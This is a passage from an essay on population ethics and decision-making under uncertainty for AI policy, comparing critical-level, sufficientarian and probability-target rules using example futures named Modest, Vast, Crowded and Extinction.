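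Vast would also fall below Extinction again if just one person in it had a life at −1, and a population of 1,001 billion would almost certainly include someone like that. So this version avoids both of the famous conclusions but still implies that extinction is better than nearly any large future people could realistically build.

### Leaving some comparisons undecided

All these rules assume that planners can rank any two populations, whatever their sizes. Bossert and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption. They keep the critical-level score, but they count one outcome as at least as good as another only if its score exceeds the other's by at least a margin that depends on the difference in population size. If neither score exceeds the other by that margin, the two outcomes are not comparable. When the populations are the same size, the margin is zero, so the outcome with the higher total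 is better.

When α is 20, a margin of 20 per person of difference in population size is enough to avoid both conclusions. It also satisfies the mere-addition principle, under which adding people with good lives never makes an outcome worse. The table compares the example futures, in billions.

| Comparison | Lead | Margin required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast over Modest | 59,685 | 19,820 | Vast is better |
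| Vast over Crowded | 67,985 | 20 | Vast is better |
| Modest over Extinction | 300 | 200 | Modest is better |
| Modest over Crowded | 8,300 | 19,800 | Undecided |
| Extinction over Crowded | 8,000 | 20,000 | Undecided |
| A billion people at −100 over Crowded | 7,880 | 19,980 | Undecided |

This is equivalent to requiring the better outcome to rank higher at every critical level α from 0 to 40. Someone who thinks α is 0 would choose Crowded over Modest, and someone who thinks it is 40 would choose Modest, so the rule does not rank the two. The rule fits an intuition that the philosopher John Broome described, and that Bossert and colleagues quote in their companion paper, that adding a person is "very often ethically neutral" across a range of welfare levels.

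"Undecided" doesn't mean equally good. If Crowded and Extinction were equally good, any improvement to Crowded would put it ahead. But if everyone in Crowded rose from 12 to 13, Crowded would clearly be better than it was, and planners still couldn't rank it against Extinction.

The last row of the table shows that a rule can avoid the sadistic conclusion and still not give the verdict most people would want. The rule no longer implies that a billion people in torment would be better than Crowded, but it doesn't imply that they would be worse either. Similarly, a future with everyone at 35 would be well above the sufficiency threshold, but its lead over Extinction would be only 15 per person, so planners couldn't call it better than having no future people. They could narrow the margin, but then the sadistic conclusion would return.

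This approach suits a floor better than a full ranking. Planners need to know that some futures are clearly acceptable and others clearly aren't, but they can leave a few hard cases open until they have to choose between the two futures in one of them. A government deciding whether to risk extinction to avoid Crowded, for example, would need another basis for its decision.

### What planners owe to people who don't exist yet

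Planners could ask what they owe to whoever will exist, rather than rank populations, but this approach faces the non-identity problem. Parfit held that who a person is depends at least partly on the egg and sperm they grew from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, many policies indirectly affect when people conceive, and so who is born. A decision to speed up AI would change where people worked and whom they met, and after a few generations the population might consist entirely of people who would not otherwise have existed.

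Suppose a reckless plan for AI leads to Vast, and Dana is one of the billion people at 5. Under a more careful plan she would never have been born. Harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the reckless plan hasn't done that to Dana. It seems to follow that she has no complaint.

Meyer and Roser, in *Enough for the Future*, reply that an action also harms a person if it causes them to fall below a level of welfare to which they are entitled. This threshold account doesn't require comparing Dana's life with a world in which she doesn't exist. If she is entitled to 20 and the plan leaves her at 5, the plan has harmed her. They also keep the usual account, so an action can harm an existing person by making them worse off, even if they stay above the threshold. Dumitru (2023), in *Threshold Conceptions of Harm and Non-Identity*, defends a similar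 proposal, on which future people have rights and others owe them corresponding duties.

Meyer and Roser then argue that the threshold should be sufficientarian. If it depended only on equality among future people, any level of misery would be acceptable as long as everyone shared it. If it were the present generation's level, a poor generation would never have to save so that its successors could have enough. If planners just gave extra weight to the worse off, future people might be so numerous that tiny gains to each of them would outweigh severe losses to people now. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, describes the same worry as being "outvoted" by future people, who could outnumber people alive today by more than a billion to one.

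The threshold account doesn't require anyone to create the best-off people they can. In one of Meyer and Roser's examples, a woman has a disease that would give a child conceived now a slight handicap but still leave it well above the threshold. If she first has three months of treatment, she can have a healthy child, but it will be a different child. She may have good reasons to wait, and even an obligation, but she doesn't owe it to the first child, who would have had enough. By the same reasoning, planners who choose Modest over Vast wrong nobody in Modest, but if they choose Vast, they harm a billion people unless they bring them up to 20.

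This seems right about Dana, but it is harder to accept as a general account of harm if the threshold is high. About 80% of people now fall below the standard researchers use for decent living. If θ were set at that standard, most parents in the world would be harming their children by having them, even though most of those children will probably be glad to have been born. Meyer and Roser accept that the content of people's rights depends on the conditions of their society, which would lower the threshold in poor countries. A lower threshold makes the account more plausible but less useful as a standard for a rich civilisation with advanced AI, unless the threshold rises with wealth.

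In *Why intergenerational sufficientarianism is not enough*, Heikkinen (2025) criticizes the view that people's duties to future generations are to make sure those generations have enough. Heikkinen surveys the reasons philosophers have given for this view, sets out several precise versions of it, and argues that none has all the advantages its supporters claim and that every plausible version has serious further problems.

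Meyer and Roser admit that weak sufficientarianism, which only gives extra weight to people below the threshold, also lets the interests of huge numbers of future people outweigh those of people alive now. So they choose absolute priority, which prevents small gains to well-off future people from outweighing the needs of anyone who lacks enough today. But unlike the weak version, absolute priority is open to Widerquist's objection that people alive now might have to give up everything they have above the threshold for one person in Vast.

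As an alternative, Heikkinen (2026) proposes in *Equality and the Future* that people should promote a future whose members relate to one another as equals, without domination. He plans to apply this to population size. The proposal does not call for equality across all of history, which would make the prospect that future people will be better off than people today a reason not to create them. For AI, it would draw a distinction that welfare numbers don't capture, such as whether the billion people at 5 in Vast are merely unlucky or are controlled by the other 1,000 billion. It gives no obvious reason to prefer a future with people to one without, since nobody dominates anyone in an empty world.

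### When extinction comes out ahead

The rules differ most on what a future must be like to be better than having no future people. The table assumes, as before, that existing people's lives are the same either way.

| Rule | A future is better than extinction if |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | average welfare is above 0 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, α = 20 | average welfare is above 20 |
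| Critical-level sufficientarianism, θ = α = 20 | nobody is below 20 and somebody is above it |
| Critical-level sufficientarianism, θ = 0 and α = 20 | nobody is below 0 and average welfare is above 20 |
| Margin of 20 per person, α = 20 | average welfare is at least 40 (undecided between 0 and 40) |

Accounts based on duties to future people don't produce a ranking, but they give little reason to oppose extinction on those people's behalf. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives one reason why. On his view, the suffering in a possible life can require people not to create that life, while the happiness in it can help to justify creating it but never requires anyone to do so. Planners who held this view could be permitted to bring about Vast, but wouldn't have to do so for the sake of the people in it.

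In practice, extinction from AI would probably also make existing lives worse, and this can reverse the verdict even under absolute priority. Suppose that 8 billion people now alive would each reach a lifetime welfare of 30, but an AI takeover kills them all early and leaves them at 15. With the threshold θ at 20, each person falls 5 short, for a combined shortfall of 40 billion, compared with 15 billion in Vast. Critical-level sufficientarianism now ranks Vast above Extinction. The takeover's harm to 8 billion actual people also counts against it on the threshold account of harm.

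But this protection depends on the numbers. If 3 billion people in Vast were at 5 instead of 1 billion, the shortfall there would be 45 billion, and it would again be better for everyone on Earth to die young. There is also no protection against an extinction in which people live out good lives in the company of machines and stop having children.

A floor based on a sufficiency threshold needs a separate condition against extinction, and it shouldn't give absolute priority to shortfalls when the number of people can change. Planners can adopt both requirements without agreeing on a critical level. Every rule in the table ranks Modest above Extinction, so supporters of any of them could accept a future like Modest as good enough. They would still disagree about Crowded, which only the total utilitarian considers better than having no people.

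## Setting the target when outcomes are uncertain

The rules so far rank outcomes, but planners choose between plans, each of which could lead to several outcomes. Suppose there are two plans. The secure plan has a 95% chance of Modest and a 5% chance of Extinction, while the ambitious plan has a 60% chance of Vast and a 40% chance of Extinction. An outcome counts as acceptable here if it has people in it and at least 99% of them reach the threshold θ of 20. Modest is acceptable, and so is Vast, where 99.9% of people reach it.

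| Measure | Secure plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an acceptable outcome | 95% | 60% |
| Expected total welfare (billions) | 475 | 48,003 |
| Expected critical-level score, α = 20 (billions) | 285 | 35,991 |
| Expected average welfare, with Extinction at 0 | 47.5 | 48.0 |

Planners who want the best chance of an acceptable outcome choose the secure plan. Total utilitarians choose the ambitious one, which has about 100 times the expected total welfare. If Extinction is worth 0, the secure plan has the higher expected value only if Modest is worth more than about 63% (0.60/0.95) as much as Vast. Someone who judges futures by average welfare would put Modest just below that threshold and find the two plans almost equally good.

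### Chances of success as expected values

Maximising the chance of success is a special case of maximising expected value, in which every acceptable outcome has a value of 1 and every other outcome has a value of 0. The expected value of the secure plan is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, which is its chance of success. The graph of this value function is a step from 0 to 1 at the bar. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an OK outcome, has the same form.

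People who adopt a probability target can accept the usual standards of rational choice. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) proves that someone who maximises the chance of meeting a target satisfies Leonard Savage's axioms, which economists often use to define rational choice under uncertainty. Such a person does reject the idea that outcomes keep getting better above the target.

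Few people are sure where the bar should be, and the mathematics can include that doubt. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, imagine a person who wants to stay above some minimum but knows it only roughly. Let *T* be the uncertain bar. The value of an outcome *x* is then the probability that *x* meets it:

U(*x*) = P(*T* ≤ *x*).

For example, planners could score each future by the highest welfare level that at least 99% of its people reach, which is 12 in Crowded, 50 in Modest and 80 in Vast. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the right bar is 10, a 60% chance that it is 20, a 20% chance that it is 40 and a 10% chance that it is 70. A future's value is its chance of meeting the bar, so Crowded is worth 0.1, Modest 0.9 and Vast 1. The secure plan scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the ambitious plan scores 0.6.

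With more possible bars, the single step becomes many small ones and eventually a smooth curve between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on where the planners expect the bar to be. If they think low bars are most likely, the curve rises quickly and then flattens, so they avoid risks. If their beliefs form a bell shape around one level, the curve is S-shaped. They avoid risks when they expect to end up above that level, but take them when they expect to end up below it.

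Read this way, the 63% figure means that the ambitious plan is the better choice if planners think there is more than a 37% chance that Modest isn't good enough but Vast is. A total utilitarian who had to choose among only the four example futures would act like someone 99.4% sure that Modest isn't good enough. It may be more useful to argue about how likely it is that Modest isn't good enough than about whether Vast is 160 times as good as Modest.

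According to *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013), any bounded value function corresponds to some uncertain target, given a technical continuity condition and a target that is independent of the options. But total welfare has no upper bound, so no target can reproduce total utilitarianism for every possible future. Floors with several conditions, such as enough income and a share of political power, also need care, because *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that when outcomes have several dimensions, a value function can't always be rewritten as a chance of meeting targets.

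The independence condition also matters in practice. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor who needs a higher return when inflation is high. The investor can set a target for each case and add up the chances, but the result no longer matches an ordinary value function that depends only on the return. Planners for AI could also vary their target, with less justification. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, and planners decide that the bar should then be 60 instead of 20 because people could have achieved more. Modest now fails half the time. If the plans' chances are the same in both cases, the secure plan's chance of success falls to 47.5% while the ambitious plan's stays at 60%, which reverses the verdict even though nobody's life in Modest is any worse. The investor has a good reason to raise the bar, since the same return buys less,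 but these planners raise it only because they missed something better, so they are in effect aiming for the best outcome.

### Near misses and easy passes

A hard bar ignores how far an outcome misses or exceeds it, and both omissions can lead to bad choices.

Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of Modest and a 10% chance of a future in which 98% of people have enough. Another has a 91% chance of a future with everyone at exactly 20 and a 9% chance of Extinction. Planners who maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome must choose the second plan. Hardly anyone would endorse accepting a 9% risk of extinction, and much worse lives if things go well, to avoid a 10% chance that 2% of people don't have enough.

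Investors face the same problem. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) describes the strategy that maximises the probability of beating a fixed target as "essentially an all-or-nothing strategy". An investor with a limited budget does best by this measure if they reach the target in as many cases as they can afford and keep nothing in the rest, since any amount below the target counts as failure. A government with a limited budget for AI safety could reason the same way and spend nothing on making failures less severe.

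Outcomes that clear the bar also all count the same. Suppose a third plan has a 94% chance of Vast and a 6% chance of Extinction. The secure plan's chance of an acceptable outcome is one percentage point higher, so it ranks higher under a strict target, even though the third plan's benefits are far greater. An uncertain bar helps with both problems, because near misses get some credit and Vast can count for more than Modest. With the bars above, the third plan scores 0.94 and the secure plan scores 0.855.

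### Expected shortfalls

Another way to account for near misses is to measure shortfalls and average them over possible outcomes. In *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) work out how sufficientarians could do this. They assume a fixed group of at least three people and a finite number of possible states of the world, each with a known probability. A prospect lists everyone's welfare in every state.

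We can compare the threshold with each person's expected welfare, or we can work out the shortfall in each possible outcome and take the expected value. Suppose each of 10 billion people has a 99.9% chance of a life at 50 and a 0.1% chance of a life at 0. Each person's expected welfare is 49.95, well above the threshold of 20, so nobody has a shortfall in expected welfare. But anyone who ends up at 0 is 20 below the threshold, so the expected shortfall is 0.02 per person, or 200 million units in total. Adler and colleagues use the expected shortfall, which seems right for a floor, since someone who ends up destitute doesn't have enough even if their prospects were once good.

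Their rule extends the two steps of critical-level sufficientarianism to prospects. The first step now weights the total shortfall *S* in each state by that state's probability *p*:

*p*₁*S*₁ + *p*₂*S*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*S*ₘ.

The prospect with the lower result is better, and expected welfare above the threshold breaks ties. As before, the full version can give more weight to larger shortfalls.

The rule gives the same ranking to shared and scattered misfortunes if the expected shortfall is the same. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of putting everyone at 5, and otherwise puts everyone at 50. Another is certain to put a random tenth of people at 5 and the rest at 50. The expected shortfall is 1.5 per person under both policies, but by the 99% standard, the first has a 90% chance of success and the second has none. Adler and colleagues defend ranking such policies equally, using an example with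 two people, Ann and Bob. If two states are equally likely, swapping Bob's outcomes between them changes nobody's prospects, so they argue it shouldn't change how good the situation is for society. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, whose rival approach they discuss, would prefer Ann and Bob to share the same fate, because they would then be equal whatever happened. In a real AI disaster, the shared misfortune would probably be worse because fewer people would be left to help, but planners can include this in the welfare numbers because it affects how many people fall short and by how much.

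### The clash with expected utility

The two-step rule gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, and this conflicts with ordinary reasoning about risk. Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking can satisfy all three of these conditions:

- the Pareto axiom, for outcomes without risk
- absolute priority, now applied to prospects
- expected utility, which means that each outcome has a single number for its value, and the better prospect is the one with the higher average of these numbers, weighted by probability

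The proof shows that there aren't enough real numbers to give every outcome a value that matches its rank. Suppose one person is at a level *a* between 19 and 20 and everyone else is at 21. By Pareto, the outcome would have a higher value if everyone else were at 22, so each level *a* has an interval of values between those two outcomes. By absolute priority, any rise in *a* outweighs the difference between 21 and 22, so the intervals for different levels can't overlap. Each interval must therefore contain a different fraction. But there are more levels between 19 and 20 than there are fractions, because all the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the levels can't.

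Two solutions keep absolute priority. The first is to apply expected utility separately below and above the threshold, which leads to the two-step rule. The second is to give up Pareto above the threshold and minimise only the expected (transformed) shortfall, a rule Adler and colleagues call upper-limit sufficientarianism. This rule fully satisfies expected utility, and small changes in people's welfare no longer cause sudden reversals.

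One of their numerical examples, with the numbers doubled to fit a threshold of 20, shows the drawback of this. In each of three prospects, two people face the same coin toss.

| Prospect | If the coin lands heads | If it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both at 0 | Both at 60 |
| B | Both at 10 | Both at 60 |
| C | Both at 10 | Both at 70 |

The expected headcount ranks A, B and C equally. Upper-limit sufficientarianism ranks B above A but ranks B and C equally, even though both people would be better off with C if the coin landed tails. Only the two-step rule ranks C first, then B, then A. Planners who want the convenience of expected utility must therefore be indifferent to anything that happens to people who have enough.

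Another of the paper's theorems is more worrying for anyone attracted to absolute priority. It shows that absolute priority conflicts with the principle that, when everyone faces the same risk, a prospect that gives everyone higher expected welfare is better. Suppose everyone can either have a welfare level of 20 for certain or take a shared gamble, with a 99.9% chance that everyone reaches 80 and a 0.1% chance that everyone ends at 19. The gamble gives each person an expected welfare of about 79.9, but absolute priority requires society to refuse it.

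Views that give extra weight to the worse off, without a threshold, also violate this principle. They can rule out a gamble that slightly raises everyone's expected welfare if a bad outcome would leave everyone worse off. A large enough gain or a small enough risk usually makes the gamble acceptable under these views, but not under absolute priority.

### One person in a billion cases

The problem is easiest to see when the risk is tiny. Suppose 10 billion people can either all have a welfare level of 21 for certain, or all have 80 with a one-in-a-billion chance that one of them ends at 19 instead. The second option adds 590 billion units of welfare. The first is still better under the two-step rule, because it has no expected shortfall and the second has one of a billionth of a unit.

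Upper-limit sufficientarianism gives the same answer, so restoring expected utility doesn't solve the problem. Using the expected headcount doesn't solve it either. The 99% standard does better because both options are certain to meet it, so planners can choose the second, better option on other grounds. The earlier rule that subtracts *w* times the sum of squared shortfalls from total welfare also allows that choice, unless *w* is above about 5.9 × 10²⁰.

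Adler and colleagues present this attention to unlikely shortfalls as distinctive of their approach, and it has some appeal when the alternative lets officials ignore rare disasters. But every real policy has some chance of leaving someone below the threshold, so planners who followed the rule strictly would have to choose between AI policies by comparing chances far too small to estimate.

The paper leaves changes in population to future work, so its theorems don't directly cover the secure and ambitious plans. If planners extended the first step to them, the secure plan would have an expected shortfall of 0 and the ambitious plan 0.6 × 15 = 9 billion. Certain extinction would also have a shortfall of 0, so it would rank above the ambitious plan. If extinction instead left a shortfall of 40 billion by cutting short the lives of the 8 billion people now alive, as in the earlier example, the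 expected shortfall would be 2 billion for the secure plan, 25 billion for the ambitious plan and 40 billion for certain extinction. This order is more sensible, but it still depends on the numbers chosen.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

Expected value has the opposite problem. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, calls it "fanatical" to prefer a tiny probability of arbitrarily large value to a guarantee of a modest amount. A total utilitarian who maximises expected value would give up Modest for a one-in-a-billion chance of a future with more than 6.25 billion billion people at 80, and extinction otherwise. *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* describes a similar choice for one person, who is offered a potion that will almost certainly kill them but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving them a happy life of a trillion years. Drinking it gives an expected 1,000 years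 of happy life, so the fanatic drinks it.

Absolute priority is in one respect a more extreme rule than expected value, because it treats the smallest chance of the smallest shortfall as outweighing any gain above the threshold. Under expected value, the size of the prize limits the risk worth taking, so even a total utilitarian would stop gambling on Vast once the chance of achieving it was small enough. But the mistakes of absolute priority are less dangerous in this example, since they leave everyone with enough.

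Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks, and Wilkinson sets out several. One is having to turn down trades that look very attractive. Someone with a guaranteed benefit could trade it for a 99% chance of ten times as much, then accept another 1% reduction in the chance for another tenfold increase, and so on. Each trade seems worth taking, but after about 2,060 of them the chance of getting anything is one in a billion. Anyone who prefers the original guarantee has to refuse at some point, or give up the idea that if each option is better than the last, the final one is better than the first. Planners with a strict probability target refuse at once, as they did when they chose the secure plan over a 94% chance of Vast. That seems too early. An uncertain bar lets them accept some trades and refuse later ones, once the extra benefits add almost nothing to the probability of being good enough.

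Another drawback is that a ranking may depend on events that no choice affects. Suppose planners avoid fanaticism by letting the value of total welfare level off once the total gets high enough. If they count everyone who has ever lived, the happier the ancient Egyptians were, the less a new benefit is worth. Adler and colleagues adopt an independence condition that rules this out, because evidence that Cleopatra led a miserable life shouldn't influence public policy today. The 99% standard has the same problem if it covers everyone in history, because ancient poverty would make it harder for any future to pass. Counting only the lives that a future adds, as in the example futures, removes the Egyptians from the calculation.

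Avoiding fanaticism also doesn't justify ignoring every small probability. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, supposes that an attempt to improve the far future has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. He argues that it has unwelcome implications to claim that no such attempt could be better than a certain benefit to people alive now, however many future people it would help. He doesn't conclude that people must always choose the attempt, because the better prospect may not be the one they ought to choose. A 1 in 1,000 chance is also much more ordinary than one in a billion. Governments regulate dams and aircraft to prevent accidents far less likely than 1 in 1,000, and a safety measure that lowers the risk of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points could easily be worth its cost.

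### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these rules require probabilities, and the 95% and 60% in the example are invented. Careful people may give very different estimates for real AI plans. Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the evidence is too poor to say how likely the possible outcomes are, or even to list them all.

One response is robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a version developed at RAND, an American policy research institute. In one study it describes, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. They built a simulated economy, searched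 for combinations of assumptions consistent with the evidence, and kept 1,611 as plausible futures. They then looked for a policy that did nearly as well as the best one across a wide range of cases, rather than one that did best on the assumptions they favoured. They found that the combination could be more effective than the tax alone under certain conditions, such as when people could learn about new technologies by adopting them.

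To apply this to AI, suppose five teams estimate the two plans' chances of an acceptable outcome, and planners consider a chance of at least 80% satisfactory.

| Team | Secure plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 92% | 60% |
| 4 | 85% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |

The secure plan is satisfactory on four teams' estimates and the ambitious plan on two, so robust satisficing favours the secure plan. Planners don't have to decide which team is right. More formally, each option's score is the size, or weight, of the set of probability estimates on which its expected value is good enough.

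Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why we should ask which plan is good enough on the most probability estimates, rather than which is best on the most. They treat each estimate as a voter. Suppose a secure plan is best on six of ten estimates and an ambitious plan is best on the other four, so the secure plan wins. If the secure plan is split into two nearly identical versions, run by different agencies and each best on three estimates, the ambitious plan wins with four, although nothing important has changed. Counting every estimate on which a plan is good enough avoids this problem, because both secure versions keep their support. This is a strong advantage in AI policy, because officials can divide almost any plan into as many versions as they like.

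The argument works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. The RAND researchers usually measure a plan by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best available plan, so adding a new option can change which plans are satisfactory. Mogensen and Thorstad reject this and give a second reason for a fixed standard. A runaway greenhouse effect that made Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if people discovered that it had become unavoidable. The same point counts against raising the standard for Modest whenever something better was possible.

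A harder objection is that robust satisficing may depend on hidden probabilities. To say that a plan works in most scenarios, planners have to decide how much each scenario counts. If they count all possible futures equally, robust satisficing is the same as maximising the chance of success as if all futures were equally likely, which returns them to the step function. For the version that uses probability estimates, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that if no single estimate is the correct one, the weights don't have to be probabilities of being correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, and they think the objection is harder to avoid when planners count futures directly.

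The weights matter. If five more teams copied the fifth team's model with small changes, the secure plan would be satisfactory on only four of ten estimates. So planners should group similar models together and publish the weights they use. The method also has no long record of success, because nobody has yet seen the results of using it for decisions about the distant future. It may be most useful for showing planners which assumptions would make a plan fail.

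### Success under moral uncertainty

Planners can be unsure about values as well as facts. They may disagree about which outcomes are acceptable, and no amount of modelling will settle that. A success target can include this by giving each moral standard a probability of being correct. The expected success of a plan is

π₁*p*₁ + π₂*p*₂ + … + π*ₖpₖ*,

where *p* is the probability that a standard is correct and π is the plan's chance of meeting that standard. The table shows an example with three standards.

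| Standard | Probability that it is correct | Secure plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of people reach 20 | 50% | 95% | 60% |
| At least half the total welfare of Vast | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| There are people, and all of them reach 20 | 20% | 95% | 0% |
| Expected success | | 66.5% | 48% |

The ambitious plan never meets the third standard, because a billion people in Vast are at 5. If planners keep the probability of that standard at 20% and move probability from the first standard to the second, the secure plan ranks higher until the second reaches about 49%. A planner could therefore be quite sympathetic to total utilitarianism and still choose the secure plan.

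Because success always lies between 0 and 1, no moral view can dominate the decision by treating the stakes as astronomical. That prevents a kind of fanaticism about values, but it also discards information. A utilitarian might reasonably complain that the second standard treats a future with half the welfare of Vast as no worse than Vast itself. Some views also have no influence on the choice between plans. All four example futures meet a standard that requires only that nobody suffer terribly, so that standard adds the same amount to both plans. A religious view on which every available future is unacceptable adds nothing to either. People who hold such views may still care a great deal which plan is chosen.

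Another difficulty arises if people judge plans as well as outcomes. Someone might find Vast acceptable but think it wrong to impose a 40% risk of extinction to reach it. The formula counts every arrival at Vast as a success unless planners write that objection into the standard.

### Choosing a rule for AI decisions

These rules suit different decisions. Expected value works well when risks are well understood and no single failure would be disastrous. For example, a health ministry choosing between two AI systems for reading scans can measure their errors and compare the benefits. The RAND researchers also accept expected value for well-defined risks. *How to think about an uncertain future* similarly defends using expected value to compare global health charities with good evidence, but says it is often the wrong tool for highly uncertain long-term choices.

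Expected shortfalls are more useful for designing protections after AI has changed the economy. Officials could estimate how many people would lose their income under different schemes and how far below the threshold they would fall. As when outcomes are certain, the weight on those shortfalls should be large but finite.

For choices that risk extinction or permanent loss of control, a probability target works better as a requirement than as the only goal. Planners could require at least a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome, then choose the qualifying plan with the highest expected value. Under this rule, they would reject the ambitious plan but prefer a 94% chance of Vast to a 95% chance of Modest. The 90% figure is partly arbitrary, and if no plan reaches it, planners need a fallback, such as choosing the plan most likely to produce an acceptable outcome.

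When models disagree as much as the five teams' do, planners can apply the requirement to each model and count the models in which each plan meets it. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisfactoriness as necessary for a rational choice but not always sufficient, so planners could then choose among the remaining plans on other grounds. At a minimum, they could discard any plan that is never better than another and is worse in some cases.

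## What a floor gives up, and whether to stop there

A plan with a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome can still lead to a future far worse than others within reach. In their chapter for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most detailed argument that this gap is usually enormous. They call a future mostly great if it is at least half as good as a best feasible future. A moral view is easygoing if it counts a wide range of likely futures as mostly great, and fussy if it counts only a narrow range, such as fewer than 1 in 100 surviving futures, assuming people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. If the correct view is fussy, planners who secure a floor and then stop will almost certainly miss most of the value they could have had.

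### How one mistake could cost so much

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Often even the victims didn't see that these practices were wrong. Forethought attributes the practices to prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, so a richer society might not avoid equally serious moral errors.

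Neither owning digital minds nor giving them full voting rights is safe on every reasonable moral view. Suppose that most minds in a future society are digital workers who enjoy their work, that humans own them, and that everyone approves of the arrangement. It may still be wrong to own a being with moral status, however content it is, or switching one off may be as bad as a death. If either is true, the society is committing a serious wrong billions of times over. If its founders had given digital minds full voting rights to avoid this, those minds could have multiplied faster than humans and soon outvoted them, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some distinctive way.

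Welfare raises a similar problem. Today, money, health and education make people better off on almost any account of what a good life is, but a civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between accounts. It might create beings that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody, which would waste nearly everything if knowledge and love matter in themselves. A civilisation of scholars and artists would be the opposite mistake if only feelings matter, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss.

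Even a technical choice, such as a discount rate, could do this much damage. If a government gives welfare 2% less weight for each year of delay, a life 500 years from now counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a life today. If that discount is a mistake, the government could sacrifice almost the whole future for a small benefit now, and the people who received the benefit would have little reason to complain.

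These cases show that a large hidden loss is possible. To show that it is likely, we would need to know roughly how often such mistakes happen and how they combine.

### Value as a product

Forethought offers a simple model of this. Suppose the value of the future depends on *N* factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1, and that the scores multiply:

V = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ.

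When the scores are multiplied, one very low score makes the whole result low. Six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. A future of happy, free people who are all copies of one another might have scores like these, with the very low one for diversity.

Suppose each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the others. The average score is 0.5, so the average value of a future with *N* factors is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five factors. In the five-factor case, a quarter of futures reach a value of at least 0.034, and 1 in 1,000 reaches 0.48.

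The model also gives the share of futures that are mostly great. With five factors, the probability that V exceeds some level *c* is

1 − *c*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24), where *L* = −ln *c*.

A future has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth more than 0.64, so a best feasible future is worth 0.64 and a mostly great one must be worth at least half that, or 0.32. Only about 0.6% of futures reach 0.32, which makes this a fussy view.

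These figures are very sensitive to the assumptions. The scores are doubtfully independent, because a society wise enough to get one hard moral question right is more likely to get the next one right. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the average value rises from 0.03 to 0.17 and about 13% of futures are mostly great. Changing the range of the scores matters even more. If they are independent but always fall between 0.8 and 1, the average value is 0.59 and more than 90% of futures are mostly great. Nobody has measured the range or the correlation. The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because its lowest value is 0. It shows how a fussy view could be right, but is little evidence that one is.

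The model can also support a floor. Suppose planners could guarantee that every factor scored at least 0.5, with all scores from 0.5 to 1 equally likely and the factors independent. The average score would be 0.75 and the average value 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, nearly eight times the average without a floor. If they guaranteed that minimum for only one factor, the average value would be 0.047. So if value is a product, a floor with several separate requirements may do much more good than its modest level suggests, though the average future would still be far worse than the best one.

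### Linear and bounded views

Forethought's second argument doesn't rely on the product model. It sorts moral views by how the maximum value people could achieve grows with the resources they control.

On a linear view, twice the resources can support twice the value. Total utilitarianism is roughly linear at large scales, since twice as many planets could support twice as many people. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. On this view, it also matters how resources are used, because some use produces more value per unit than any other, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. If most other uses are less than half as efficient, even a universe full of free and happy people could fail to be mostly great.

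Forethought thinks the best uses of resources are probably far better than most, as the best experiences seem to be. In a survey it cites, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill co-wrote with Guive Assadi, is more cautious. It recommends agnosticism about the stronger claim that the best uses produce over a thousand times as much value as the average of the other likely uses. Sensations such as brightness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some evidence indicates that pleasant feelings do too, which suggests that extremes are rarer. The essay also warns against inferring too much from the fact that nearly all possible uses of matter are worthless. Nearly all possible arrangements of metal aren't working cars, but a car company will probably still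 build one. Even if future people use resources well, linear views remain fussy because of scale.

A bounded view sets a ceiling on value, which is one way to avoid accepting a tiny chance of an astronomically good future in exchange for a decent one. For example, let W be total welfare in billions of units and let

V = W/(W + 500).

V approaches 1 as W grows but never reaches it. Modest scores 0.5, Crowded 0.96 and Vast 0.994. Modest is therefore just over half as good as Vast, although Vast has 160 times as much welfare.

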